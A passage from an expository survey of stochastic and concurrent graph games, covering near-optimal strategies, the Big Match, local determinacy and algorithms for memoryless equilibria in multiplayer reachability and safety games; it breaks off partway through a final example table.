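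The probabilities in near-optimal strategies can be extremely small. Suppose player 1 has to get through two rounds of hide or run, and returns to the first whenever she hides and player 2 waits. She runs with probability a in the first round and b in the second. If player 2 throws in the second round, she loses with probability b, so b can be at most ε to keep her risk within ε. If he waits in the second round, she returns to the first about 1/b times, and he can throw there each time. Her total risk is roughly a/b when a is much smaller than b, so a has to be about ε².

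Each additional stage squares the smallest probability again. Bertrand and colleagues show that with k stages, a memoryless strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε must use some move with probability at most

ε^(2^(k−1)).

With five stages and ε = 0.01, this is 10^(−32). In a symmetric version of the game, both players need probabilities that small. Writing such a strategy down can therefore take exponential space, although polynomial space is enough to compare the game's value with a given number.

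Deciding whether player 1 can win with certainty, or nearly so, is much easier. De Alfaro and colleagues give a linear-time algorithm for finding the vertices from which she can surely reach the target, and quadratic-time algorithms for finding those from which she can reach it almost surely or limit-surely. These sets of vertices depend only on which transitions have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are.

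### Shapley's theorem for discounted games

Discounting removes the reason to wait ever longer. Shapley proved in 1953 that every finite discounted zero-sum game has a value and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies, even when they move simultaneously. Fink and Takahashi proved that memoryless equilibria also exist in finite discounted games with any number of players.

The proof replaces the maximum or minimum in the one-step equations with the value of a small matrix game. Given a guess v for the value of every vertex, the matrix at vertex s has one row for each of player 1's moves and one column for each of player 2's. Each entry is the immediate reward plus λ times the expected v of the next vertex. The new guess at s is the value of this matrix game when both players may mix. As in Fink's proof, repeated updates converge to a unique solution. Both players can then play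 optimally by using an optimal mixture for the matrix at each vertex.

In hide or run, suppose that getting home in round t pays λ^t. If the game has value v, the matrix is

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | λv | λ |
| Run | λ | 0 |

Player 1 runs with the probability p that makes her payoff the same in both columns, so

(1 − p)λv + pλ = (1 − p)λ = v.

This gives

p = √(1 − λ)/(1 + √(1 − λ)) and v = 1 − √(1 − λ).

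For λ = 0.99, she runs with probability 1/11 and the value is 0.9. For λ = 0.9999, she runs with probability 1/101 and the value is 0.99. The optimal probability p of running approaches 0 as λ approaches 1, but without discounting, never running (p = 0) guarantees her nothing. In a turn-based game, by contrast, some pair of positional strategies is optimal for every λ close enough to 1.

The value can also be irrational even when all the numbers in the game are rational. For λ = ½, it is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Bertrand and colleagues use such square roots to show that comparing the exact value of a concurrent discounted game with a given number is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with an integer.

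### The Big Match

Memoryless strategies can get arbitrarily close to the value of every finite concurrent reachability game. They can fall much further short of the value in mean-payoff games, such as Gillette's 1957 game, later named the Big Match. In each round, player 2 picks 1 or 0 while player 1 decides whether to continue or stop.

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 continues | Reward 1, then another round | Reward 0, then another round |
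| Player 1 stops | Reward 0 forever | Reward 1 forever |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to ½ by tossing a fair coin to choose an action in every round. While player 1 continues, her rewards average ½, and if she stops, she is equally likely to get 0 forever or 1 forever.

Without memory, player 1 can guarantee only 0. If she stops with positive probability in every round, player 2 always picks 1, and she eventually stops and gets 0 forever. If she never stops, he always picks 0, and she again gets 0.

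Finite memory does not help player 1. Suppose player 2 first picks 1 in most rounds but 0 with a small probability δ. Because both picks remain possible, player 1 eventually either stops or enters a group of memory states in which she never stops, whatever he picks. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of these has happened by some fixed round T. After round T, player 2 always picks 0. If she stopped by then, she gets 1 with probability only δ, and if she never stops, her average is 0. Her expected payoff is therefore at most 2δ.

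Player 1 can't do better either if her choices depend only on the number of rounds so far. For any ε > 0, there is a round T after which she stops with probability at most ε. Player 2 can pick 1 up to round T and 0 afterwards. Player 1 then gets 0 unless she stops after T, so her expected payoff is at most ε.

In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson showed that player 1 can come as close to ½ as she likes if she keeps track of player 2's earlier picks. She starts with a score of N, a positive whole number. She adds 1 whenever he picks 1 and subtracts 1 whenever he picks 0. When her score is m, she stops with probability

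1/(m + 1)².

She rarely stops when he has often picked 1, because her rewards have been good and stopping would be dangerous, but she is more likely to stop when he has often picked 0. If her score falls to 0, she stops for certain.

To find out what this strategy guarantees, let g(m) = m/(2(m + 1)). If player 2 picks 1, player 1 gets 0 if she stops, and otherwise her score rises to m + 1. If he picks 0, she gets 1 if she stops, and otherwise her score falls to m − 1. For every m ≥ 1,

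(1 − 1/(m + 1)²) · g(m + 1) = g(m),

1/(m + 1)² + (1 − 1/(m + 1)²) · g(m − 1) = g(m).

So the expected value of g, with her final payoff replacing g once she stops, stays the same whichever number he picks. At m = 0, she stops and gets at least g(0) = 0. If she never stops, her score never falls below 0, so his picks of 0 never outnumber his picks of 1 by more than N. Her long-run average is then at least ½, more than g(m) for any m. Her expected payoff is therefore at least g(N) = N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.49 for N = 49.

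No strategy of player 1 guarantees her ½. If she never stops, player 2 can keep her payoff below ½ by always picking 0. Otherwise, take a shortest sequence of his picks after which she stops with positive probability. If he picks 1 immediately after that sequence and tosses a fair coin in every other round, her expected payoff is below ½. The Big Match therefore has ε-equilibria for every ε > 0 but no Nash equilibrium.

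Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite concurrent mean-payoff game has a value. In their near-optimal strategies, the player uses an optimal strategy for a discounted game but keeps changing the discount factor, becoming more patient when her rewards have been close to the value or better, and less patient when they have been much worse. In the discounted Big Match, with the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − λ so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1, the value is ½ for every λ. Player 1's optimal probability of stopping is (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), so a more patient player stops less often, as in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy.

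These strategies violate a simple version of the sunk-cost principle, according to which a player should ignore past gains and losses that no longer affect the future. Even with discounting, past rewards can matter if a player does not know exactly how patient she is. Neyman (2026) proves in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that every finite zero-sum game has strategies that are nearly optimal for a range of similar time preferences, but these strategies may have to depend on the history.

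The amount of memory player 1 needs in the Big Match depends on how she updates it. According to Bertrand and colleagues, a clock and a fixed number of memory states guarantee her only 0 if the updates are deterministic. In 2018 Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman proved that a clock and a single bit are enough to come within any ε > 0 of ½ if she can update the bit at random.

### When simultaneous moves do no harm

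At some vertices, moving at the same time makes no difference. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, give a test for this that looks at each vertex separately. The local interaction at a vertex is a table in which player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and the entry is the next vertex or, if chance also plays a part, a distribution over next vertices.

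A marking labels each outcome in the table as good or bad for player 1. The table is determined if, for every marking, some row contains only good outcomes or some column contains only bad ones. A table with n different outcomes has 2^n markings, so small tables are easy to check by hand. Bordais and colleagues give five examples, shown here with slashes between the rows.

| Local interaction | Determined? | Reason |
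|---|---|---|
| x y / y x | No | If only x is good, every row and every column contains both a good and a bad outcome |
| x x / y z | Yes | If x is good, the top row is good. If x is bad, a column is bad unless y and z are both good, and then the bottom row is good |
| x x z / x y y / z y z | Yes | Any two of the outcomes fill a row and also fill a column |
| x y z / y x z / z z z | Yes | If z is good, the bottom row is good, and if z is bad, the right-hand column is bad |
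| x x z / x z y / z y y | No | If only z is good, every row and every column contains exactly one good outcome |

The first table is matching pennies. The fourth table contains matching pennies in its top left corner but is still determined, because either player can force z.

Hide or run fails the test when getting home is the only good outcome. In the Big Match, player 1 stays at the same vertex whenever she continues, so the game looks like the second table if we record only the next vertex. But the reward for continuing depends on player 2's pick, and in the model used by Bordais and colleagues, the colour of a step depends only on the vertices at its two ends. We therefore have to give the two ways of continuing separate outcomes. If the good outcomes are continuing with reward 1 and stopping with reward 1, the table becomes matching pennies and fails the test.

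If every local interaction is determined and the game has no chance, then for every Borel objective one of the players has a pure winning strategy. Borel objectives form a very large class that includes every objective considered so far. For parity objectives, the winning strategy is also positional. In finite arenas with chance, both players have optimal positional strategies for parity objectives.

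To prove these results, Bordais and colleagues compare each game with a turn-based version in which one player moves first at every vertex and the other sees that move before answering. Moving first is generally a disadvantage. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 would be certain to lose if she moved first and certain to win if she moved second. In a determined table the order does not matter. If player 1 can answer every column with a good outcome, no column is entirely bad, so some row must be entirely good, and she can choose that row without knowing player 2's move. Pure strategies for the turn-based version therefore carry over to the concurrent game. The same comparison extends the earlier test of monotonicity and selectivity to finite memory.

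The condition is also the weakest possible for a single table. Bordais and colleagues show that, for any table that is not determined and any objective that some plays satisfy and others do not, pure strategies are not enough in some game where the players interact at just one vertex, using that table. Pure strategies may still be enough in other games that use the table, and the table does not always rule out an optimal mixed strategy. In the game with the two windows, player 1's coin toss is optimal although the local interaction is matching pennies. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* characterises the local interactions that always leave the reaching player with an optimal strategy, possibly a mixed one.

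### Approximate equilibria with more players

When the players' interests only partly conflict and they do not discount the future, exact equilibria do not always exist, as the game hide or run shows. Researchers therefore ask whether every finite concurrent game with long-run average payoffs has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. They often also require a single strategy profile to be an ε-equilibrium, with nearly the same payoffs, in every sufficiently long finite version of the game.

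Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has such equilibria. Neyman lists two other important classes where they exist: turn-based games with any number of players, as Thuijsman and Raghavan proved in 1997, and three-player absorbing games, as Solan proved in 1999. In an absorbing game, the players stay at one vertex until some combination of their moves sends them to a terminal vertex. Whether such equilibria exist in all finite games with three or more players is, according to Neyman, a foundational open problem.

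Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, proved that undiscounted equilibria exist in another class of absorbing games, with any number of players. In these games, players receive nothing until the game ends, and every final payoff is positive. Two combinations of moves that let the game continue are linked if they differ in only one player's move, and these links divide such combinations into connected groups. A group is rectangular if it contains every combination that can be formed from the individual moves appearing in it. The theorem also requires that no group be rectangular.

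For example, suppose that two players each have a button and the game ends only if both press at once. The three combinations of moves that continue play are connected, but the group is not rectangular because it lacks the combination in which both press. When neither is pressing, both must change their moves to end the game. Solan and Vieille observe that non-rectangular groups are exactly those where some exit requires two or more players to change their moves together.

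One way to construct an equilibrium is from a series of finite blocks. In each block, the players follow an ε-equilibrium of a finite game that ends with positive probability. If the game does not end in that block, the expected payoffs from the next block serve as its final payoffs. The players punish anyone who departs from the plan.

The theorem does not apply to games in which any one player can end the game by quitting, because play then continues only if nobody quits, and a single combination is always rectangular. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, studied a more general version of these games, in which the payoffs for quitting can change over time with information that all the players observe. They proved that an ε-equilibrium always exists with three players. In part of the proof, they use a periodic profile,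 as Flesch and colleagues did in their three-player game.

For more than three players, Simon and colleagues proved that an ε-equilibrium exists if the information still to come always contains enough randomness. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses meets this condition. A sequence of coins that land heads with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on does not, because with positive probability heads eventually stops appearing. The players use the random information as a shared signal to determine who should quit next, and with what probability. Simon and colleagues do not know whether the condition is necessary. Their result is for games played in rounds. In 2005, Laraki, Solan and Vieille found a three-player game in continuous time that has no ε-equilibrium for small ε.

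It is easier to prove that an ε-equilibrium exists when the players can use signals from outside the game. If any player can quit and the payoffs do not change over time, a public random signal in every round is enough for an ε-equilibrium with any number of players. In a companion paper, Solan and Vieille extended this to all games with positive final payoffs and no earlier payoffs, including those with more than one non-terminal vertex. If a mediator can send each player private signals throughout play, every finite game has an ε-equilibrium.

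## Building a memoryless equilibrium for several players who each win or lose

Exact equilibria are easier to find when the players take turns, chance plays no part, and each player either wins or loses. If every player wants either to reach a target or to stay in a safe set, a memoryless equilibrium exists for any number of players, and an algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Two players don't have to randomise from any given start. With more players, randomisation may be necessary if one memoryless profile has to work from every start.

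### Two players

In *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, Hansen and Raskin (2019) give a short proof that two players with reachability or safety objectives always have a positional equilibrium from a given start. They consider, for each player, the zero-sum game in which the opponent wants only to make her lose. This is an ordinary reachability or safety game, so one side has a positional winning strategy.

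Suppose player 1 can win from the start whatever player 2 does. She uses a positional strategy that guarantees this, and player 2 uses a positional best reply. Neither can gain by deviating, because she already wins and he is doing as well as he can against her strategy. The same argument works if player 2 can guarantee a win. If neither can, each has a positional strategy that makes the other lose. When both use these strategies, both lose, and neither can win by changing only their own strategy.

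For example, in the four-vertex arena from the beginning, player 1 moves from a to b or x, and player 2 moves from b to a or y. Suppose that player 1 wants to reach y and player 2 wants to reach x. Player 1 can stop player 2 from winning by always moving to b, and player 2 can stop player 1 from winning by always returning to a. If both do this, the token circles forever and both lose. This is an equilibrium because each player's only other move leads to the opponent's target. Player 2 does better in another equilibrium, where player 1 moves to x and player 2 still plans to return from b to a.

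The proof doesn't extend to three players. If no player can guarantee a win, the others can still work together to stop any one player from winning. But the move needed at a vertex to stop one player may differ from the move needed there to stop another, and a positional strategy allows only one move per vertex. The proof also requires an arena without chance. Hansen and Raskin's main result is that there is a game with chance vertices in which two safety players have no memoryless equilibrium.

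### Six players in a circle

Alluwaym and colleagues describe a game in which six players, a to f, stand in a circle in alphabetical order, and whoever holds the token passes it to one of their two neighbours. Each player cares only about whether the token stays in their neighbourhood, which is the player and their two neighbours.

| Player | Neighbourhood | The player wins if the token |
|---|---|---|
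| a | f, a, b | is ever outside it |
| b | a, b, c | never leaves it |
| c | b, c, d | is ever outside it |
| d | c, d, e | never leaves it |
| e | d, e, f | is ever outside it |
| f | e, f, a | never leaves it |

So a, c and e have reachability objectives, while b, d and f have safety objectives. Each player has two positional strategies, so the three reachability players can choose theirs in eight ways. In two of these they all pass in the same direction, and in the other six one passes in the opposite direction to the other two. Rotating or reflecting the circle turns each of the eight into one of the following two cases, and neither can be part of an everywhere equilibrium.

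In the first case, a passes to b, c to d, and e to f. If b passes the token to c, it goes on to d and b loses. If b passes it back to a, the two keep exchanging it and b wins. So in an everywhere equilibrium b must pass to a, and for the same reason d must pass to c and f to e. But then a loses when the token starts at a, because b always returns it. If a passed to f instead, f would pass the token to e, outside a's neighbourhood, and a would win.

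In the second case, a and c both pass to b, while e passes to f. Player f must pass back to e, because passing to a would send the token on to b, outside f's neighbourhood. Only the choices of d and b remain.

- If d passes to e, both a and c have a winning move that they aren't using. Player a could pass to f, who would pass to e. Player c could pass to d, who would also pass to e. Meanwhile, b passes either to a or to c, and whoever receives the token just exchanges it with b. That player loses from their own vertex and would gain by changing.
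- If d passes to c, then e loses from e, because f always returns the token. By passing to d instead, e would get the token to c and win.

So the game has no positional everywhere equilibrium. The same reasoning works if a, c and e have Büchi objectives, wanting the token to leave their neighbourhoods infinitely often, and b, d and f have co-Büchi objectives, wanting it to stay in theirs from some point on.

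Suppose that every player tosses a fair coin to decide where to pass. The token then visits all six vertices infinitely often with probability 1, so a, c and e win from every start. Players b, d and f lose, and none of them can gain by deviating alone. Whenever b passes the token, it goes to a or c, who passes it out of b's neighbourhood with probability ½. Whatever b does, the token stays inside through ten such rounds with probability 2^(−10), or about 0.001, and stays inside forever with probability 0. Uniform mixing is therefore an everywhere equilibrium.

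If all six players passed the token forwards, from a to b to c and so on, it would also visit every vertex, but this would not be an equilibrium because b could win by returning the token to a. Mixing prevents b from winning this way because neither a nor c always returns the token to b. Only a, c and e need to mix. If they toss coins and b, d and f always pass forwards, the safety players still cannot keep the token in their neighbourhoods, and the reachability players still win with probability 1.

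### The circle from a single start

If the token always starts at a, the circle does have a positional equilibrium. Let a pass to f, f to e, e to f and d to e. The moves of b and c make no difference. The token goes from a to f and then moves between e and f forever. Player a wins when the token reaches e, and f wins because the token never leaves f's neighbourhood. Since a lies outside the neighbourhoods of c, d and e, players c and e have won at the start and d has lost. Player b loses but never holds the token.

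The choice of d matters only in the version with Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, where e has not won at the start and now loses. But if e passes the token to d, d returns it, so the token still never leaves e's neighbourhood.

By symmetry, there are similar equilibria from c and e. When play starts at b, let b pass to a, a to b and f to a. Player b wins, and a cannot win because both of a's neighbours return the token. Rotating this profile gives equilibria from d and f. Every start therefore has a positional equilibrium, but these equilibria cannot all be combined into one. For example, f passes to e in the equilibrium from a, but to a in the equilibrium from b.

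When play has a single fixed start, the game with reachability and safety objectives can even have a positional subgame-perfect equilibrium. If play starts at a, the outcome is undecided only for a, b and f. The new equilibrium keeps the moves of the first one and has b and c pass to each other. If a deviates by passing to b, b passes to c, which is b's best move, and a wins anyway. None of the three can gain after any other history either.

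To rule out positional subgame-perfect equilibria too, Alluwaym and colleagues add a seventh vertex, owned by a seventh player, with edges to all six others, and start the game there. The new vertex is safe for b, d and f and is not a target for a, c or e. Starting there therefore makes no player win or lose, and the first move can take the token to any vertex of the circle. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium from each of these vertices, so a positional one would give a positional everywhere equilibrium for the circle, which does not exist. With Büchi and co-Büchi objectives the extra vertex is unnecessary, because earlier moves never affect who wins and the token can reach every vertex from a.

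### An algorithm for finding a memoryless equilibrium

In the circle, the players reach an equilibrium if they all mix everywhere. In other games, some players must stick to fixed moves, and it is hard to decide who should mix and where. The algorithm of Alluwaym and colleagues starts with the parts of the arena that the token cannot leave and builds a strategy profile backwards from there.

A vertex is settled once the algorithm has fixed the moves there and recorded which players win from it. The algorithm also deletes edges it has ruled out. A leaf component is a set of unsettled vertices where the token can get from any vertex to any other and no remaining edge leads out of the set. The algorithm uses five rules, named here for convenience.

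| Rule | When it applies | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| Win | An unsettled vertex has an edge to a settled vertex from which its owner wins | Fixes that edge and settles the vertex |
| Discard | An unsettled vertex has at least two edges left, and one leads to a settled vertex from which its owner loses | Deletes that edge |
| Follow | An unsettled vertex has one edge left, and it leads to a settled vertex | Fixes that edge and settles the vertex |
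| Confine | No unsettled vertex has an edge to a settled one, and in a chosen leaf component some player would lose if everyone mixed evenly but could win with positive probability by changing alone | Fixes positional moves that keep the token in a part of the component where this player wins, and deletes the player's other edges there |
| Mix | No unsettled vertex has an edge to a settled one, and no player in the chosen leaf component could gain in this way | Makes every vertex in the component choose evenly among its remaining edges, and settles them all |

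After Mix, a reachability player wins from the component if it contains a target, and a safety player wins if every vertex in it is safe. After Win or Follow, a reachability player wins from the new vertex if that vertex is a target or if the player wins from the vertex the edge leads to. A safety player wins from the new vertex if that vertex is safe and the player wins from the next one.

The following arena uses all five rules. Player 1 wants to reach t, player 2 wants to avoid r, and player 3 wants to reach s.

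| Vertex | Owner | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| h | Player 3 | m, s, p |
| m | Player 1 | s, t, p |
| s | Player 1 | m |
| t | Player 1 | m |
| p | Player 2 | q, r |
| q | Player 1 | p |
| r | Player 1 | p |

Initially, the only leaf component is {p, q, r}. If player 2 mixed at p, the token would eventually reach r and she would lose. But she can win from p and q by always moving from p to q, so Confine fixes that edge and deletes the one from p to r.

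Now {p, q} is a leaf component. Both p and q have only one edge left, so Mix involves no randomisation. Player 2 wins from both vertices, while players 1 and 3 lose. Follow then settles r, whose only edge leads to p. Nobody wins from r, since player 2 has already lost there.

Player 1 loses from p, so Discard deletes the edge from m to p. Discard also deletes the edge from h to p, because player 3 loses from p. This creates a new leaf component, {m, s, t}. In Mix, player 1 tosses a fair coin at m to choose between s and t. The token visits both s and t infinitely often with probability 1 and never reaches r, so all three players win. Player 3 wins from both m and s, so Win can fix either edge from h.

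The coin toss here isn't necessary. The positional profile in which player 1 always moves from m to t and player 3 always moves from h to s is also an everywhere equilibrium, but player 3 would lose if play started at m. The algorithm mixes without first checking whether a positional choice would suffice.

The algorithm finishes the six-player circle in one step. The whole circle is a leaf component, and no safety player could gain if the others mixed evenly, so Mix settles all six vertices.

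Every step settles a vertex or deletes an edge. This holds for Confine because the part of the component where the player wins cannot be the whole component, or she would win even if everyone mixed. Some edge must therefore lead from this part to the rest of the component. That edge must belong to her, because she could not keep the token in this part if another player owned an edge leading out. The number of steps is thus at most the number of vertices plus edges. In the example this limit is 19, and the algorithm takes seven steps, counting each deletion by Discard separately.

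### Why later choices do not upset earlier ones

The algorithm fixes moves at some vertices before choosing moves at the others. Alluwaym and colleagues prove by induction that the profile is an equilibrium from every vertex already settled, however the remaining moves are chosen.

A player who wins from a settled vertex does so with probability 1, so she cannot gain by changing strategy. Suppose a player loses from a settled vertex v. If she has a safety objective and v is unsafe for her, she has already lost. Otherwise, if she owns v, she loses from every vertex she could move to, because an edge to a settled vertex from which she wins would have triggered Win, and Discard removes only edges to settled vertices from which she loses. If another player owns v, the moves fixed there also lead only to vertices from which she loses.

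So however she deviates, each move takes the token either to a vertex settled earlier or to another vertex in the same mixed component. The token can move to earlier vertices only finitely often, so it eventually stays in one mixed component. If she has a reachability objective, she has not passed a target, because she would win from any target. If she has a safety objective, she cannot keep the token among safe vertices in this component with positive probability, because the algorithm would then have applied Confine. She therefore loses with probability 1.

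Confine must work even though the other players' moves are not yet fixed. Suppose a safety player can avoid unsafe vertices with positive probability against opponents who choose evenly at random among their remaining edges. These opponents use every remaining edge again and again, so she must be able to bring the token to a set of safe vertices that none of their edges leaves. She can then keep it there whatever they do. Later steps only delete more edges, so her moves still win.

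In the example, player 2's choice of q is secure because player 1 can only return the token to p. If the algorithm had mixed on {p, q, r} without checking first, player 2 would have lost with probability 1 and could have won by unilaterally changing strategy.

The result is a memoryless everywhere equilibrium in which each player wins with probability 0 or 1 from every start. Like the earlier memoryless everywhere equilibria, it is also subgame-perfect. Deterministic turn-based games in which some players want to reach a target and others want to stay in a safe set therefore always have a memoryless equilibrium, whatever the number of players. Hansen and Raskin had left this question open for three players in 2019.

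### The 0–2 Muller objectives

The theorem of Alluwaym and colleagues also covers some Muller objectives, which depend on the set of vertices visited infinitely often. A Muller objective belongs to the 0–2 class if, for each winning set, either all its subsets or all its supersets also win. The empty set is ignored because every play visits some vertex infinitely often.

The name comes from parity objectives with priorities 0, 1 and 2, where a set of vertices wins if its largest priority is even. A set that contains priority 2 therefore wins, and so does every superset. A set that contains only priority 0 also wins, and so does every subset. Every other set has largest priority 1 and loses. The class includes Büchi objectives, which need only priorities 1 and 2, and co-Büchi objectives, which need only 0 and 1.

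Another example is the objective that two vertices x and y either both recur or both do not. A set containing both x and y still wins if other vertices are added, and a set containing neither still wins if vertices are removed. Horn's four-colour objective is not in the class, because {a, b} wins but its subset {a} and its superset {a, b, d} both lose.

The algorithm works for these objectives with almost no changes. When everyone mixes in a leaf component C, the play visits every vertex of C infinitely often with probability 1. If C contains a winning set for a player whose supersets are all winning, then C is also winning for her. A player who loses under mixing can therefore win inside C only through a set whose subsets are all winning. She has to bring the token to such a set and keep it there, as a player with a safety objective would. She wins whichever of its vertices are visited infinitely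 often, so her moves stay winning if the others later use fewer edges. Win and Follow copy the list of winners from the next vertex, because the start of a play does not affect a Muller objective.

The full theorem covers every finite deterministic turn-based game in which each player has a reachability, safety or 0–2 Muller objective. The players' objectives may be of different kinds. Every such game has a memoryless profile that is subgame-perfect and an equilibrium from every vertex. The six-player circle shows that this profile may have to be randomised even with the simplest of these objectives. The theorem does not extend to the opposite class, 1–3, in which every losing set has this property instead, because some two-player games in that class have no memoryless equilibrium.

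### When nobody has to mix

The players do not need to mix if every target and every unsafe vertex is absorbing (terminal). Alluwaym and colleagues prove that games with reachability and safety objectives then have a positional profile that is subgame-perfect from every vertex. There is nothing to randomise at an absorbing vertex. Any larger leaf component contains no targets or unsafe vertices, so every safety player wins there and no reachability player does, whichever edges the players choose. The algorithm can therefore fix one edge at each vertex of the component instead of mixing.

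The circle does not satisfy this condition, because the token can keep moving after it reaches one player's target and affect other players who have not yet won or lost.

In *A Note on the Nash Equilibria of Some Multi-Player Reachability / Safety Games*, Kehagias (2018) had earlier stated a similar result for games that stop as soon as the token enters any player's target or unsafe set. He first discounts the game, so that reachability players want to reach their targets early and safety players want to delay reaching unsafe vertices. He then turns Fink's memoryless equilibrium into a positional one, as he does in his proof for pursuit games.

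That step has the same flaw here. Suppose that player 1 can move from x to either of two targets, y and z, and that z, but not y, is unsafe for player 2. From w, player 2 can move to x or take a path that reaches another vertex unsafe for him in three steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, his loss on this path is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If player 1 tosses a fair coin at x, player 2's expected loss from moving there is only ½ · 0.9², or about 0.41, so the players are in equilibrium if he moves to x. Player 1 is indifferent between y and z, so Kehagias's step allows her always to choose z. But player 2 would then lose 0.81 by moving to x, so he would rather take the path.

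Unlike the theorem on pursuit games, this one is true. The proof works backwards from the vertices where play stops, settling vertices in rounds.

1. If a vertex has an edge to one settled in the previous round, and this leads to a good outcome for its owner, fix that edge. For a reachability player, a good outcome is to reach her own target. For a safety player, it is to stop anywhere that is safe for him.
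2. If all of a vertex's edges lead to settled vertices with bad outcomes for its owner, fix one that leads to a vertex settled in the previous round.
3. When no more vertices can be settled, each remaining vertex has an edge to another unsettled vertex. Fix any such edge, so that play from these vertices never stops.

Reachability players who win do so as early as they can. Safety players who cannot avoid an unsafe vertex move to the vertex settled last, which delays reaching an unsafe one as long as possible. No player can therefore gain by changing one move at any vertex, and with discounting this makes the profile an everywhere equilibrium. The profile is also an equilibrium when the players care only about winning, because a reachability player who receives nothing in the discounted game cannot reach her target, and a safety player who suffers a loss in that game cannot avoid one.

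Alluwaym and colleagues describe their result as a slight generalisation of Kehagias's. Their result also guarantees subgame perfection, and their proof constructs the equilibrium directly instead of using a fixed-point theorem.

The stopping rule makes Kehagias's result much narrower than the one he announces in his introduction, which covers all deterministic turn-based games in which every player wants to reach a target, or every player wants to stay in a safe set. In an ordinary reachability game, play continues after one player has won, so others can still win later. In the six-player circle, every vertex is a target for some player, so under the stopping rule the game would end before anyone moved. Kehagias also remarks that a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium must be memoryless. The circle with its seventh vertex is a counterexample. Like all games with ω-regular objectives, it has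 pure subgame-perfect equilibria with finite memory, but none of its pure subgame-perfect equilibria are positional.

### Players who rank several outcomes

The result on absorbing vertices also applies to games with terminal vertices in which each player divides the outcomes, namely the terminal vertices and endless play, into good and bad ones. A player has a reachability objective for her good terminals if endless play is bad for her, and a safety objective of avoiding her bad terminals if it is good. These objectives are of the required kind, so the game has a positional everywhere equilibrium.

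A game of this type can lack a positional equilibrium only if some player distinguishes at least three levels of outcome. In *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games*, Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2025) study whether a positional equilibrium exists from a given starting position when each player ranks all the outcomes strictly. Two-player games always have one, but there is a game with three players and three terminals that has none.

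With more players, some further condition is needed to guarantee a positional equilibrium. Boros and colleagues prove that one exists if each player owns only one vertex, or if there are at most three terminals and every player prefers all of them to endless play. They conjecture that the second result holds for any number of terminals.

The proof is short when each player owns one vertex and endless play is the worst outcome for everyone. If no terminal is reachable from the start, nobody can affect the result. Otherwise, whenever all of a vertex's edges lead to terminals, we fix its owner's favourite and treat the vertex as that terminal. If the start becomes a terminal in this way, the choices already made form an equilibrium. If not, we take a shortest path from the start to a terminal. The last player on the path chooses her favourite among the terminals she can reach in one move, the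 other players on the path follow it, and the players off the path move to non-terminal vertices.

Only the last player on the path now moves to a terminal. No earlier player on a shortest path has an edge to a terminal, so if another player deviates, the token either comes back to the path and reaches the same terminal or cycles forever, which is worse. The last player has already chosen her best terminal. If she moves elsewhere, play never ends, because the token either returns to her or cycles without her.

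Boros and colleagues prove the case of three terminals, where players may own many vertices, by considering a smallest possible counterexample. If a player could move directly from a vertex to their favourite terminal, the other edges from that vertex would be unnecessary, and deleting them would give a smaller counterexample. An edge to the player's least favourite terminal would also be unnecessary, since any equilibrium that ends at a terminal already gives the player something at least as good. So every edge to a terminal would have to lead to its owner's second choice, and a similar argument rules out this case too. With four or more terminals, an edge can lead to a second or third choice, and this proof no longer works.

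In the six-player circle, each player also owns only one vertex, but the theorem of Boros and colleagues does not apply because these players do not regard all endless plays as equivalent. For example, b wins if the token moves between a and b forever but loses if it moves between d and e forever.

### Games with only reachability or only safety players

The circle requires both players who want to move the token away and players who want to keep it close. Alluwaym and colleagues leave open whether games with only reachability objectives, or only safety objectives, always have positional equilibria. This is open for equilibria from a single start, everywhere equilibria and subgame-perfect equilibria. Hansen and Raskin's argument shows that two players have a positional equilibrium from each start. For any number of players, a single positional equilibrium works from every start if all the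 targets or unsafe vertices are absorbing.

With only reachability players, the algorithm never needs Confine, because mixing gives everyone the best chance of reaching a target inside a leaf component. If the component contains a cycle that passes through every vertex exactly once, the players can follow this cycle instead of mixing. They still visit every target in the component, and a player without a target there still cannot win. For example, if b, d and f had no objectives in the six-player circle, everyone could pass the token forwards.

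The difficult components are those without such a cycle, like {m, s, t} in the earlier example, where the token has to return to m between visits to s and t. In that example, player 1 can solve the problem by always choosing her own target. In a larger component, several players may each have to choose between different loops, and one player's choice may give another a reason to change theirs.

Safety players create a different difficulty. If they all lose when everyone mixes, none of them can keep the token in a safe set on her own. But once the other players fix their moves, a safety player may be able to, and her new moves may help or harm someone else.

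Even if some of these games turn out to have no positional equilibrium, a limited amount of memory is enough for a pure equilibrium from any given start. Main (2023), in *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games*, proves that n players need at most n² memory states each if they all have reachability objectives, and at most n² + 2n if they all have safety objectives. These bounds hold for arenas of any size, including infinite ones. From any equilibrium, Main constructs one within these bounds in which every player who won in the original still wins.

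## Games with no memoryless equilibrium, even with mixing

The theorem that guarantees a memoryless equilibrium assumes that every player either wins or loses, that all Muller objectives belong to the 0–2 class, and that the graph has no chance vertices. If we drop any one of these assumptions, some games have no memoryless equilibrium, whatever probabilities the players use.

### Matching pennies played in turns

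Player 1 owns a vertex x with edges to a and b, which both lead to a vertex y. Player 2 owns y, which has edges to c and d, and both lead back to x. Alluwaym and colleagues give the players Muller objectives that turn this loop into a form of matching pennies.

| Vertices that recur, besides x and y | Winner |
|---|---|
| a and c, or b and d | Player 1 |
| a and d, or b and c | Player 2 |
| c, d and only one of a and b | Player 1 |
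| a, b and only one of c and d | Player 2 |
| All four | Nobody |

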